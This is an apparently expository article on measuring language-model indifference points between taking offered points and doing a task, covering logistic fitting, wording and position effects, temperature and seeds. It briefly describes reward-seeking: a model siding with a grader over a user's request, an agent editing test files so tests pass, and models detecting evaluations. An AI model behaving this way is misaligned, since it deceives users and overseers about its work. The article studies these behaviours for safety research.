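# How stable language model indifference points are across rewordings, random seeds and model versions

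## What an indifference point is and why its stability matters

An indifference point is the size of an offer at which a chooser takes each of two options half the time. Economists use indifference points to measure preferences that people cannot easily state, such as how much money makes up for an hour's wait or what sure sum they would accept in place of a lottery ticket. Researchers now ask the same kind of question of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. An indifference point is sometimes called a "switch point" or "trade-off point", and usually a "certainty equivalent" when the choice is between a gamble and a sure amount.

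AI safety researchers have a particular reason to care about indifference points because of how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The resulting model might do good work because that is what its developers wanted, or it might pursue the score. These two motives look alike as long as good work is the only way to score well. Offering the model score without work could in principle distinguish them, and the size of the offer it accepts would then indicate how much the score matters to it compared with everything else.

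The answer would have practical uses. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares a partly reward-motivated AI to a hungry dog that obeys its trainer only while obedience looks like the best way to get food. The dog stops obeying when the trainer can't see it or when there is spilled food nearby. People can't closely check much of the safety research they would like AI systems to do, so it may be better to give such a system the reward it wants so that it can focus on the work. This plan assumes that the system wants reward.

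### A score or a task

In this invented example, a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs code on its own) faces a programming task worth 100 points. It completes tasks of this kind 80% of the time and gets nothing when it fails. The prompt also lets it take *s* points immediately and stop instead. The experimenter repeats the choice many times with values of *s* from 10 to 150 and records how often the agent takes the points. The agent's indifference point is the value of *s* at which it takes the points half the time.

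Suppose first that the agent cares only about its score and that the work itself has no downside. Attempting the task earns 0.8 × 100 = 80 points on average. The agent therefore works when *s* is below 80 and stops when *s* is above 80, so its indifference point is 80.

An agent that also cares about getting the user's program to run loses more than points when it stops. If that additional loss is equivalent to *v* points, the agent stops only when offered at least 80 + *v*. With *v* = 30, it turns down a sure 100 points, the most it could earn from the task, and stops only at 110. If *v* is large enough, it rejects every offer on the experimenter's list.

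Effort pulls the other way. If doing the task carries a cost equivalent to *c* points, an agent averse to effort will settle for less than 80, and with *c* = 25 it will settle for 55. Putting the pieces together:

indifference point = 80 + *v* − *c*

There is some evidence that both terms can differ from zero in real models. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models a choice between two versions of the same job, one twice as long as the other, and had each model carry out the version it picked. At equal output length, the models usually chose the short version more often when the job was tedious (sorting words alphabetically, converting Roman numerals) than when it was creative (writing metaphors or crossword clues). The gap was larger in more capable models. The experiment offered no points, so it suggests that these models prefer to avoid dull work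 but doesn't measure how many points they would give up to avoid it.

By contrast, Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, let Claude models explore four virtual rooms of letters on different themes, then added coin rewards to the themes. Claude Opus 4 stayed with the theme it had preferred, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 moved to whichever theme earned the most coins.

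The formula is weak because it combines at least two unknowns into one number. An agent with *v* = 30 and *c* = 30 switches at 80 and looks like a pure score maximiser. So does an agent that has no interest in the score but follows an instruction to collect as many points as possible. The 80% is also the agent's true success rate, which the agent may not know. A score maximiser that estimates its chances at 60% will switch at 60.

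Caution also lowers the indifference point, as effort does, because the offer is certain and the task is a gamble. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured certainty equivalents in current models in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*. They note a similar ambiguity in their own method, since a chooser may prefer a small sure sum because it dislikes risk or because it has little use for a larger one. In the invented example, the experimenter could separate caution from effort by replacing the task with a lottery that pays 100 points 80% of the time. The lottery would take no effort, but caution would still lower the point.

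### Reward-seeking and exploit heuristics

Whatever scores a model's output, in training or in a test, is its grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking in so far as it has some internal picture of its grader and acts on its beliefs about what earns that grader's approval. The tendency becomes visible when those beliefs conflict with what users or developers want. In one of their transcripts a user asks for an odd number, while a block of data attached to the prompt shows a grader that rewards even ones. The model, a late training version of OpenAI's o3, works through the mismatch and sides with the grader. (Their main method goes further and changes a model's beliefs about the grader by additional training.)

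A model can also score well by habit. The standard example is an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by circling and crashing into targets for points, without ever finishing the race. It had found a flaw in the scoring, but it didn't need to represent a scorer. Such a habit is an exploit heuristic, meaning a learned behaviour that happens to raise scores and involves no representation of the grader or of reward. Another case could be a coding agent that edits the test file whenever a test fails, because this worked in training. Højmark and colleagues exclude CoastRunners-style behaviour from reward-seeking, though they concede that the boundary is blurred because models can be more or less aware of the training situation.

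The distinction matters because the two predict different behaviour outside the training tasks. A reward-seeker should look for whatever the grader rewards in a new setting, whereas a habit of editing test files has no effect where there are no test files. Nor does the habit affect how an agent responds to the offer in the score-or-task example. An agent with this habit but no interest in points might turn down every offer, so its indifference point would look like that of an agent devoted to the work, even though it would cheat once it started the task.

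A reward-seeker could also turn the offer down if it doubts that any real grader will count the points, which exist only as words in the prompt. Partly for this reason, Højmark and colleagues avoided stating grader preferences in the prompt. A capable model may disbelieve such a statement, or recognise a test and act on what it thinks the evaluator wants to see.

### When the number moves

Suppose the experimenter finds an indifference point of 80 and later measures it again. The offer is the same, but several other things may have changed.

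A language model writes text one piece at a time. At each step it assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces, and software draws one of them. Because of this draw, called sampling, the same prompt can produce "task" on one run and "points" on the next. The experimenter may also have used a paraphrase, a rewording with the same meaning, such as "finish now with 60 points" for "take 60 points and stop". Most applications put a system prompt, a standing block of text that sets the model's role and rules, before the user's message, and this text differs between applications. The model itself may also differ, because developers save its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) at intervals during training and again at release. Each saved state is called a checkpoint.

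Suppose the indifference point is 80 under one wording and 40 under another. Taken at face value, the first figure indicates a pure score maximiser and the second an agent that counts the task's effort as a loss of 40 points. Both come from the same model facing the same offer, so neither number describes the model. Reporting the average, 60, does not solve this, because the average depends on which wordings the experimenter happened to try. Instability also makes model versions hard to compare. If an earlier checkpoint gave 80 and a later one gives 65, the drop of 15 might be an effect of training, but it is weak evidence of one when swapping in a synonym can produce a drop of 40.

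Such shifts occur in practice. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models' choices over economic trade-offs change with how the options are presented. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) inferred how much models would pay for features of a hotel stay and found that the effect of paraphrasing depended heavily on the model. The prices inferred for Gemini 3.1 Pro were fairly stable. Those for Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, varied so widely that some were negative, which would imply paying for a feature under one wording and paying to avoid it under another.

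However, not every shift in an indifference point is an error. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues use "stability" for small changes that don't alter the task, such as the order of the options or the phrasing. They use "consistency" for larger changes, such as who receives the payoff or whether it comes in money or computing hardware, and note that a sensible chooser might well answer differently in different contexts. Reward-seeking may also vary with context. Højmark and colleagues treat it as a property of a model on a specified range of inputs, because a model might attend to graders in coding tasks that resemble its training and ignore them in ordinary chat. An indifference point that differs between a coding tool and a chat window may therefore be correct in both, but context can't justify a difference between the wordings "stop" and "finish now".

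### Whether it repeats, and what it means

Two questions about an indifference point need different evidence. The first is whether a second measurement, with new samples or an equivalent prompt, gives about the same point. The second is what a repeatable point means, and in particular whether it reflects a motive to obtain reward. A point must be repeatable to support a claim about motive, but even a perfectly repeatable point may have nothing to do with motive. For example, a model that has learned to multiply 0.8 by 100 in problems like this will answer 80 every time.

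A measured indifference point can be misleading. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026), people and models played a fishing game in which they filled nets with one kind of sea animal at a time and scored for each full net. Switching to another animal emptied the net, but was often the better move. The indifference point was how large the advantage of switching had to be for a player to be as likely to switch as to stay. For an ideal player it is zero. People averaged 3.17 and the model Qwen3 32B averaged 2.67, a difference that was not statistically reliable. By this measure, the model was as reluctant as people to abandon a goal. But it filled fewer nets than people did and made worse choices when it switched, and the researchers attributed the similarity to generally poor play. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched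 in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each of those, so its indifference point was in theory infinite. Its behaviour was very repeatable, but it looked more like fixation than like requiring a large advantage before giving up a goal.

A second reason for care is that what a model chooses may not affect how hard it works. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) used paired choices to measure which outcomes models preferred, then told them that winning a writing contest would fund one of those outcomes. None of the models wrote reliably better for an outcome it preferred, although telling them to try harder did improve the writing. *Artificial Effort* (2026) likewise found no effect of promised payment on the performance of 23 models across eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort. Neither experiment offered a score in place of the work, but the results make it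 risky to assume that a model with a stable indifference point between doing a task and skipping it for a score would also work harder for a higher score.

### What the evidence covers

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have measured how well an indifference point between score and effort repeats across runs, paraphrases or checkpoints. The nearest work covers parts of the problem. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) adapted an earlier experiment that set points against pain. Models picked 1, 2 or 3 to earn that many points, and one of the numbers carried a consequence with a severity from 0 to 10. For example, picking 3 might bring shutdown or a loss of computing capacity. Of 48 pairings of model and consequence, 15 had a switch point inside that severity range and 26 showed no detectable trade-off. The experiment did not test effort, because typing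 "3" is no more work than typing "2".

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) tested repeatability in *Motivation in Large Language Models*. They asked five older models twice to rate their motivation to do each of a range of tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the two sets of ratings correlated at about 0.88. They also had models choose between two tasks and carry out the chosen one. But they did not include an offer of varying size, so they could not estimate an indifference point.

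Most evidence about the stability of these points therefore comes from other trades: guaranteed tokens against a gamble, money against a hotel view, or, in *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), euros against a user's waiting time or pain. Some of it should carry over, because each experiment puts a choice into words and varies an amount, so sampling noise and sensitivity to phrasing can affect the results in the same way. If swapping in a synonym greatly changes how much a model would pay for a hotel view, there is little reason to expect the amount it would give up to skip a task to be stable.

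It is less safe to generalise from good results. A model can calculate the expected value of a lottery over tokens, and that alone could keep its answer stable, but no similar calculation tells it how to weigh effort or finishing a job. Scores are also connected with training in a way that euros are not. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues warn that answers to lottery questions may not predict behaviour such as reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its scoring.

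## How the point is estimated and how error enters

An indifference point has to be estimated by fitting a curve to the agent's choices. In the score-or-task example, the experimenter counts how often the agent took the points at each offer and fits the curve to those counts. Some of the error in the estimate comes from having too few runs, and shrinks as runs are added. The rest comes from how the experimenter asked the question, so it remains however many runs there are.

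### From counts to a point

In this example, the offers run from 10 to 150 points in steps of 10. The experimenter puts each of the 15 offers to the agent 50 times, each time in a new conversation. The agent might take the points in 12 of 50 runs at an offer of 60, in 25 at 80 and in 38 at 100. Even if the agent's true probability of taking the points at some offer is exactly 50%, the share observed in 50 runs will differ from it by at least 7 percentage points, by chance, about a third of the time.

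To smooth out the noise, the experimenter fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁·s)))

P is the probability of taking the points. The sum b₀ + b₁·s is the logit of P, meaning the natural logarithm of the odds. A logit of 0 means even odds, 1 means about 73% and 3 means about 95%. The slope b₁ measures how fast the logit rises with each extra point on offer. Software finds the b₀ and b₁ that make the observed counts most probable, and the indifference point is the offer at which the logit is zero:

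indifference point = −b₀ / b₁

With b₀ = −4.8 and b₁ = 0.06, the point is 4.8 / 0.06 = 80.

Both fitted numbers are uncertain, so their ratio is too. The delta method is the usual approximation for the error of such a ratio. If S stands for the indifference point, then

SE(S)² ≈ [Var(b₀) + 2S·Cov(b₀, b₁) + S²·Var(b₁)] / b₁²

The fitting procedure also gives the variances and the covariance. The sum in square brackets is the squared standard error of the fitted logit at the offer S, so the standard error of the indifference point is the standard error of the logit at that point divided by the slope. In the example, with 750 runs, the logit has a standard error of about 0.11, and 0.11 / 0.06 gives a standard error of 1.8 points for the indifference point. Runs near the indifference point contribute most to the precision of the estimate. A run at 80 counts for about 17 times as much as a run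 at 10 or 150, where the answer is nearly certain in advance.

The alternative is to estimate the standard error by simulation, using a bootstrap. For the certainty equivalents in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson and colleagues collected 50 answers at each of eleven sure amounts. They then simulated 50 answers per amount, using the observed share as the probability, and refitted the curve. They repeated this 2,000 times and used the spread of the resulting points as the standard error. If all 50 original answers at some amount agree, every simulated batch agrees as well, so the bootstrap assigns no error to that amount. To avoid this, they moved each share slightly towards 50% before simulating. When a model's answers are unanimous at almost every amount, the standard error depends a good deal on how far they moved the shares.

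### An early case: points against pain

Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, applied the logistic method to nine models. In their experiment, which *Beyond Mimicry* later adapted with the same choice, the model picks 1, 2 or 3 and gets that many points. The prompt told the model to maximise points, but picking 3 also brought "a momentary feeling of pain". One version of the prompt gave the pain's intensity as a number from 1 to 10, and the other described it in words, in eight steps from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". Each model answered 50 times at each intensity. In a control version without pain, all nine models picked 3 every time.

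The trade was therefore one point (3 instead of 2) against a described pain, with no effort involved. The pain replaces the offer *s*, and the curve gives the probability of picking 3. This probability falls as pain rises, so b₁ is negative, but −b₀/b₁ still gives the indifference point. The table gives the results for five of the models, with fitted points calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Numerical scale | Verbal scale |
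|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Point at 2.9 | Switches between "mild" and "moderate" |
| GPT-4o | Point at 3.2 | Mostly avoids pain at every level |
| Command R+ | Point at 6.0 | Switches after "intense", then back at "excruciating" |
| GPT-4o mini | Mostly avoids pain at every level | Always avoids pain |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Mostly takes the points at every level | Always takes the points |

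In a second version, picking 2 brought pleasure. GPT-4o and Command R+ had a switch point on both scales, while GPT-4o mini had one only on the verbal scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the 3 points every time.

The numeric and verbal pain scales disagreed in ways that converting one to the other can't easily fix. GPT-4o accepted a pain of 2 out of 10 in all 50 runs but accepted "extremely mild" pain in only 5. Llama 3.1 405B avoided a pain of 10, described as the worst imaginable, in 16 runs but never avoided "excruciating" pain. This was only a minor problem for Keeling and colleagues, who wanted to know whether models represent the motivational force of pain at all. They thought the two scales might be different tasks for a model, and they expected switch points to shift with the prompt. The disagreement is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to infer a motive from the switch point itself.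 *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) has since reused the prompts almost word for word, so agreement between its results and the original ones could not show that the points stay the same under other wordings.

The published counts also show how a fit can fail. On the verbal scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked 3 in every run up to "mild", in 9 of 50 runs at "moderate" and never after that. Keeling and colleagues left it off their plot because of perfect separation, which occurs when the offer size sorts the two answers cleanly. The nine runs at "moderate" make the separation slightly less than perfect, but a steeper curve still always fits better, so the software keeps increasing the slope and never converges. The indifference point is still fairly certain, since it must lie between "mild" and "moderate", but the slope is unknown. The same model's numerical slope of −2.79 looks reasonable,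 but it depends on three stray answers among the 350 at levels 4 to 10, without which that fit would have failed too.

Other estimated indifference points fall outside the ladder. Llama 3.1 405B still took the points in 34 of 50 runs at a pain of 10, and its fitted curve reaches 50% at about 10.4. GPT-4o's verbal curve reaches 50% nearly two steps below "extremely mild", where the scale has no words. The most extreme case is Llama 3.1 8B, which mostly picked 2 and sometimes 1. Its slope on the numerical scale was −0.11, which was just statistically significant and implies an indifference point of about −15 on a scale that starts at 0. It would be better to report such points as "above 10" or "below 1", because only the assumed shape of the curve supports anything more exact.

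Command R+ gives the clearest example of a curve that changes direction. On the verbal scale it almost always took the points up to "intense", almost never at the next two levels, and then in 49 runs at "excruciating". Keeling and colleagues suspect that it didn't read "excruciating" as the top of the scale. A logistic curve can cross 50% only once, and when fitted to all eight levels it does so near "extremely intense", where Command R+ never took the points. The fit still gives an indifference point and a highly significant slope, so researchers need to look at the raw shares first.

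### Choices as random utility

The logistic curve may look like one arbitrary S-shape among many. For a model that answers with a single token (a word or piece of a word), there is a better reason to use it. At each step, the model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are also called logits. The softmax rule turns them into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

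Here uᵢ is the score of token i, and τ is the temperature, which controls how random the draw is. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, the economists Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster prove that this rule is a random utility model, the standard tool for analysing human choices between fixed options. In such a model, each option has a fixed value plus a random disturbance, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total. If the disturbances follow a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel distribution, scaled by τ, the softmax formula gives the exact probability that option i is chosen.

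With two options, only the gap between their scores matters:

ln(P(points) / P(task)) = (u(points) − u(task)) / τ

If the gap grows linearly with the offer, the share of runs in which the agent takes the points follows a logistic curve exactly. Economists studying people have to assume a distribution for the disturbance, but for a language model the software that draws the token determines it. If the developer has published the weights, a researcher can read the gap from one pass through the model, with no sampling error.

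The proof holds for any scores, including random ones, so it doesn't establish that a model has preferences. It also doesn't show whether the scores are consistent across different menus, which Buchanan and Foster tested in six ways. They gave twelve models pairs of investment portfolios, described by expected return and risk, and required a one-letter answer that traded one against the other.

| Test | What it requires | Scores (1 is perfect) |
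|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answering with one of the letters on offer | 0.76 to 1.00 |
| Monotonicity | Favouring a portfolio with more return and less risk | 1.00 for all |
| Continuity | Passing through indifference as a worse portfolio gradually becomes a better one | 1.00 for all |
| Transitivity | Favouring A over C after favouring A over B and B over C | 0.86 to 1.00 |
| Reflexivity | Choosing evenly between two identical portfolios | 0.00 to 0.84 |
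| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keeping the same odds between two portfolios when a clearly worse third joins them | 0.12 to 0.92 |

The models did well on tests about the portfolios themselves and badly on tests about presentation. Presentation matters more when the choice is close. Buchanan and Foster showed seven open models each menu twice, with the portfolios in swapped positions, and counted how often a model picked the same position both times. When one portfolio was better on both return and risk, this never happened in 1,260 comparisons. It happened in 14% of comparisons that traded return against risk, and in 42% of those designed to be equally attractive to the model. The average gap between the two portfolios' scores, after correction for position, was 6.1 logits in the first group, 4.2 in the second and 1.8 in the third. A bias of one or two logits toward the first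 position can easily reverse a choice when the gap is one logit, but not when it is six.

Differences in presentation make indifference points difficult to measure. The gap in preference between the two options is zero at the indifference point by definition, so the runs that carry the most information about the point are also the ones where presentation most easily flips the choice.

### How far a wording moves the point

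Suppose a new wording makes taking the points slightly more attractive at every offer by adding *d* to the logit. The new indifference point solves b₀ + d + b₁·s = 0, which gives

s = −b₀/b₁ − d/b₁

The point has fallen by d/b₁. A wording that favours the task by the same amount raises it by d/b₁.

A wording change that adds *d* = 0.6 to the logit turns a 50% share into 65%. For the agent with logit −4.8 + 0.06·s, it lowers the point by 0.6 / 0.06 = 10, from 80 to 70. For a second agent with logit −24 + 0.3·s, whose point is also 80, the same change lowers the point only to 78. The two agents look identical if the experimenter reports only the point, but the slope shows that the first is more sensitive to wording.

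For the first agent, a shift of 10 is more than five times the standard error of 1.8. Raising the number of runs per offer from 50 to 500 would cut the standard error to about 0.6, but the shift would still be 10. A small standard error therefore means only that running the same prompt again would give about the same answer.

Buchanan and Foster's estimates illustrate this division. Of the seven open models, Llama 3.1 8B had the weakest pull towards one position, at 0.17 logits, but its slope was so shallow (0.04 logits per percentage point of return) that the pull was worth roughly 4 or 5 percentage points of return. Gemma 4 31B had a stronger pull of 0.57 logits, towards the second option, but its slope was 1.48, so the pull was worth only about 0.4 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B also had the highest reflexivity score of the twelve models. The reflexivity test reflects the size of *d*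 but not its effect on an indifference point.

Rewording the portfolio question had similar effects. Under three wordings, the estimated risk aversion of Llama 3.1 8B was 0.0091, 0.0058 and 0.0002, while that of Gemma 4 stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050. The slope doesn't fully explain how much an estimate changes. Qwen 3 14B had the second-steepest slope of the open models, but its estimate still nearly doubled from one wording to another. A wording can change b₁ as well as b₀, or have an unusually large *d*.

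The division by b₁ applies whatever is being traded, but scores and effort would require new measurements of *d* and b₁.

### Steep curves and coarse ladders

A steep choice curve makes the indifference point less sensitive to rewording but harder to measure. In a stock-trading task in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026), GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 both chose the option with the higher expected value at least 99% of the time in most conditions. An agent this consistent might refuse 70 points in all 50 runs and accept 80 in all 50, so its indifference point could be anywhere between 70 and 80. If a rewording moved the point from 71 to 79, the agent's recorded choices would be the same, and the experimenter might report perfect stability.

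Even this result puts a lower limit on the slope. Fifty unanimous answers at each value suggest a true share below about 6% at 70 and above about 94% at 80, so the logit must rise by at least 5.5 over those ten points. A wording effect of 0.6 logits could then move the point by little more than 1, but an effect of several logits could move it much further.

To estimate the point more precisely, Buchanan and Foster recommend a broad first round to find roughly where a model's choices switch, then a second round with more closely spaced offers and more repetitions near that point. In their own main experiment, though, they used the same menus and number of repetitions for every model within a provider, which made the models easier to compare but the estimates somewhat less precise.

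### Temperature and reasoning

For a single-token choice, temperature has no effect on the indifference point. Dividing both scores by τ turns the logit into (b₀ + b₁·s)/τ, and τ cancels from the ratio:

−(b₀/τ) / (b₁/τ) = −b₀/b₁

At a temperature of 0.5, the first agent's logit becomes −9.6 + 0.12·s and its point is still 80. The wording effect also doubles, from 0.6 to 1.2, so the reworded prompt still gives 70. A lower temperature therefore produces a steeper curve and a smaller standard error, but rewording shifts the point by the same amount. Slopes measured at different temperatures can't be compared until each is multiplied by its temperature.

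The cancellation can fail when the model reasons before it answers. Suppose that an agent offered 80 points begins its reasoning in one of three ways. Half the time it compares the expected scores, and then always takes the points. A quarter of the time it starts from the user's need for a working program, and another quarter from a dislike of unfinished work, and in both cases it does the task. At a temperature of 1 the agent takes the points in 50% of runs, so its indifference point is 80. If each opening is a single token, lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the three probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which gives 67%, 17% and 17%. The agent now takes the 80 points in two-thirds of runs, so its indifference point must be below 80.

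The final answer in this example depends on one early token. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* that real model outputs contain a few such tokens, where a different draw leads to a very different outcome. If so, a reasoning model's indifference point depends on the sampling temperature, and a report of the point should state that temperature.

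### Answers that don't depend on the offer

The plain logistic curve treats every answer as a response to the size of the offer. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) studied language models in games about shared resources. Their choice rule also includes a lapse rate (the probability that a model picks at random) and a tendency to repeat the previous action. They argue that an analysis without such terms can mistake errors in decision-making for preferences.

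Random lapses split evenly between the two options, so they flatten the curve without moving the true 50% crossing. Lapses that favour one option shift the crossing. If the agent with slope 0.06 refuses to answer in 10% of runs and the experimenter counts each refusal as choosing the task, the measured point rises from 80 to almost 84. Keeling and colleagues counted refusals this way, as a failure to maximise points, and Claude 3 Opus refused in 38 of 50 runs at "extremely intense" pain.

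If the experimenter goes through the whole ladder in one conversation, an agent with a 0.6-logit tendency to repeat itself would switch at around 90 when the offers go up and at around 70 when they go down. Earlier answers can also have other effects. When Marks and Vollberg asked their two models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose various sums, the ratings barely grew with the amount in separate prompts but grew almost in proportion when all the amounts appeared in one prompt. These were ratings rather than choices, but they are a good reason to start a fresh conversation for each offer.

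### The option listed first

Many models favour an option because of its position. If listing the points first adds 0.6 to the logit of taking them, and listing them second subtracts 0.6, the first agent's indifference point is 70 when the points come first and 90 when they come second. An experimenter who always lists the points first will report 70 with a small standard error and see no sign of the bias.

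Using each order in half the runs brings the pooled point back to 80, but pooling can hide the position bias. Suppose the steeper agent, with slope 0.3, has a position bias of 3 logits. It also switches at 70 in one order and 90 in the other, sharply each time. In the pooled data, its share of "take the points" answers stays between 41% and 59% for every offer from 75 to 85. The agent is mostly choosing by position in that range, but the pooled data make it look as if it has only a weak preference between the two options. It is therefore better to fit the two orders separately and report both points.

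Position bias can be corrected more directly when the scores are available. Buchanan and Foster took half the difference between the gaps in the original and swapped menus, which cancels the position effect and keeps the rest. They had to do this for each menu because the bias varied. For Qwen 3 8B, it averaged about 0.3 logits towards the first option on the menus in the main experiment and about 1 logit towards the second on randomly drawn menus. A correction estimated on one ladder may therefore be wrong for another.

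Buchanan and Foster asked four small open models to explain their reasoning before choosing, and the position effect grew in all four, from 0.17 to 2.63 logits in Llama 3.1 8B. The slopes also rose, which should have made the choices harder to sway, but not by enough to offset the larger position effect. Measured in percentage points of return, the position bias roughly tripled in Llama 3.1 8B and also grew in the other three models. These models are much weaker than current reasoning models, which may behave differently.

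## Repeated runs and random seeds

A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator. The same seed always produces the same sequence, so researchers use seeds to make random procedures repeatable. In work on language models, "five seeds" can mean at least three things: five sampled answers, five randomly drawn sets of test questions or five trained models.

| Seed | What it decides | How to measure its effect | What averages it away |
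|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling seed | Which token the software draws at each step of an answer | Run the same prompt again with new seeds | More runs |
| Item seed | Which tasks, offers and wordings enter the test, and in what order | Draw a new set of items and estimate the point again | More items |
| Training seed | Initial weights, order of the data, attempts sampled in reinforcement learning | Train another model from the same recipe | More trained models |

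More runs reduce only the uncertainty that comes from the sampling seed. Suppose the experimenter in the score-or-task example draws 20 programming tasks from a pool of 500. Some tasks are more tedious than others, so a different 20 could give a different indifference point. Another thousand runs on the first 20 would only estimate the point for those 20 more precisely.

The order of the options can cause the same problem. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, with five sampling seeds each. The answers were fairly stable when the researchers slightly reworded the questions, but much less so when they reversed the order of the options. Repeating the test in one fixed order can't reveal this bias.

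Shuffling the order on every run reveals position bias but mixes it with sampling noise. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge which of two good answers was better, 50 times for each of 29 questions. At a temperature of 1, an average of 13.3% of one model's verdicts and 13.9% of the other's differed from that model's majority verdict on the same question. Because Yagubyan shuffled the two answers between runs, these figures combine the effects of sampling and position.

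### Temperature zero

Even at a temperature of zero, repeated runs of the same prompt often don't all produce the same answer. At that setting, the software always takes the token with the highest score instead of drawing one at random, so the sampling seed has no effect.

The cause is rounding. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits computes (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it rounds 100.4 down twice, but computes 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. A language model's token scores come from very long sums, and the order of addition can depend on how many requests the server is processing together. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how the resulting differences in the last digits can change which token scores highest when the top two scores are close.

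Variation between runs depends on batching as well as rounding. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work at Thinking Machines Lab, points out that the calculation can be repeatable for a given batch of requests. The user sees variation because the same request lands in different batches. Fixing the sampling seed doesn't prevent this, since the seed controls only the random draw.

Scores are close near an indifference point. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much token probabilities shifted across processors and batch sizes. The shifts were negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. That range covers offers from about 57 to 103 points for the agent with logit −4.8 + 0.06·s, but only about 75 to 85 for the steeper agent, with slope 0.3.

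The direct effect on the point should usually be small. If a change of batch altered the gap between the two answers by 0.12 logits, the first agent would switch 2 points earlier or later. The effect can be much larger in a model that reasons before answering, because one changed token can alter the rest of the reasoning. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested models at temperature zero in 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. One small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of up to 9% when the software used a common 16-bit number format, but the variation almost disappeared with 32-bit numbers.

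Variation from other causes can be mistaken for rounding error. At temperature zero, Yagubyan's two judges still departed from their majority verdicts in 2.8% and 7.9% of runs, and the rate reached 50% on one question. Yagubyan attributes this to the provider's servers, but if the order of the answers still varied between runs, position bias could explain some of it. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, considers unannounced model updates a greater threat to reproducibility than rounding or server changes.

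Even if an experimenter eliminated all these sources and got identical results from every run at temperature zero, they would learn little about the agent in use, because applications usually sample at a higher temperature. At an offer of 85 and a temperature of 1, the first agent takes the points in 57% of runs and carries on with the task in the other 43%. At temperature zero it takes the points every time, just as it does at an offer of 150. The choice curve becomes a single step, so the experimenter can't use its slope to tell whether a small change of wording could move the indifference point a long way.

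Temperature zero distorts the results further when a model reasons before choosing. The reasoning agent in the earlier example began by comparing expected scores half the time. At temperature zero it would always begin that way, so it would take 80 points in every run, and its reasons for doing the task would never appear. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) similarly argues against making models deterministic at all, because a single fixed output hides the range of what a model might do.

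### Repeats compared with rewordings

A model can also give identical answers on repeated runs and still be sensitive to wording. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) studied models that grade robots. Such a model is given frames from a video of a robot and the instruction the robot was meant to follow, and it scores the robot's progress from 1 to 5. The researchers had seven models score each of 300 video-instruction pairs ten times, then compared the spread of those scores with the spread across paraphrases of the instruction for the same video.

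| Model | Standard deviation between repeats | Standard deviation across paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward-8B | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| Average of all seven | 0.09 | 0.52 |

RoboReward-8B, a model trained specifically for this task, ran at temperature zero. Its scores did not vary between repeats, but they changed with the wording of the instruction. The other six models sampled their answers, and on average their scores varied about five times as much across paraphrases as between repeats. The paraphrase figures also include some sampling noise, because each paraphrase received only one call. Removing that noise lowers the average from 0.52 to about 0.51 (√(0.52² − 0.09²)).

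*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in advice about risky decisions. One prompt describes someone considering putting $8,000 of savings into a friend's startup. One version gives a 60% chance that the investment will lead to a positive outcome, and the other gives a 40% chance that it will not. The model answers yes, no or uncertain. In the repeatability test, three models answered 32 such scenarios at four probability levels, three times in each version.

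Even at temperature zero, two answers to the same version of the prompt disagreed in 7.12% of comparisons, compared with 34.32% for answers to different versions. When the prompt stated both probabilities, disagreement between versions fell to 6.68%, about the same as between repeated runs of one version. This is good evidence that the one-sided description of the odds caused the gap.

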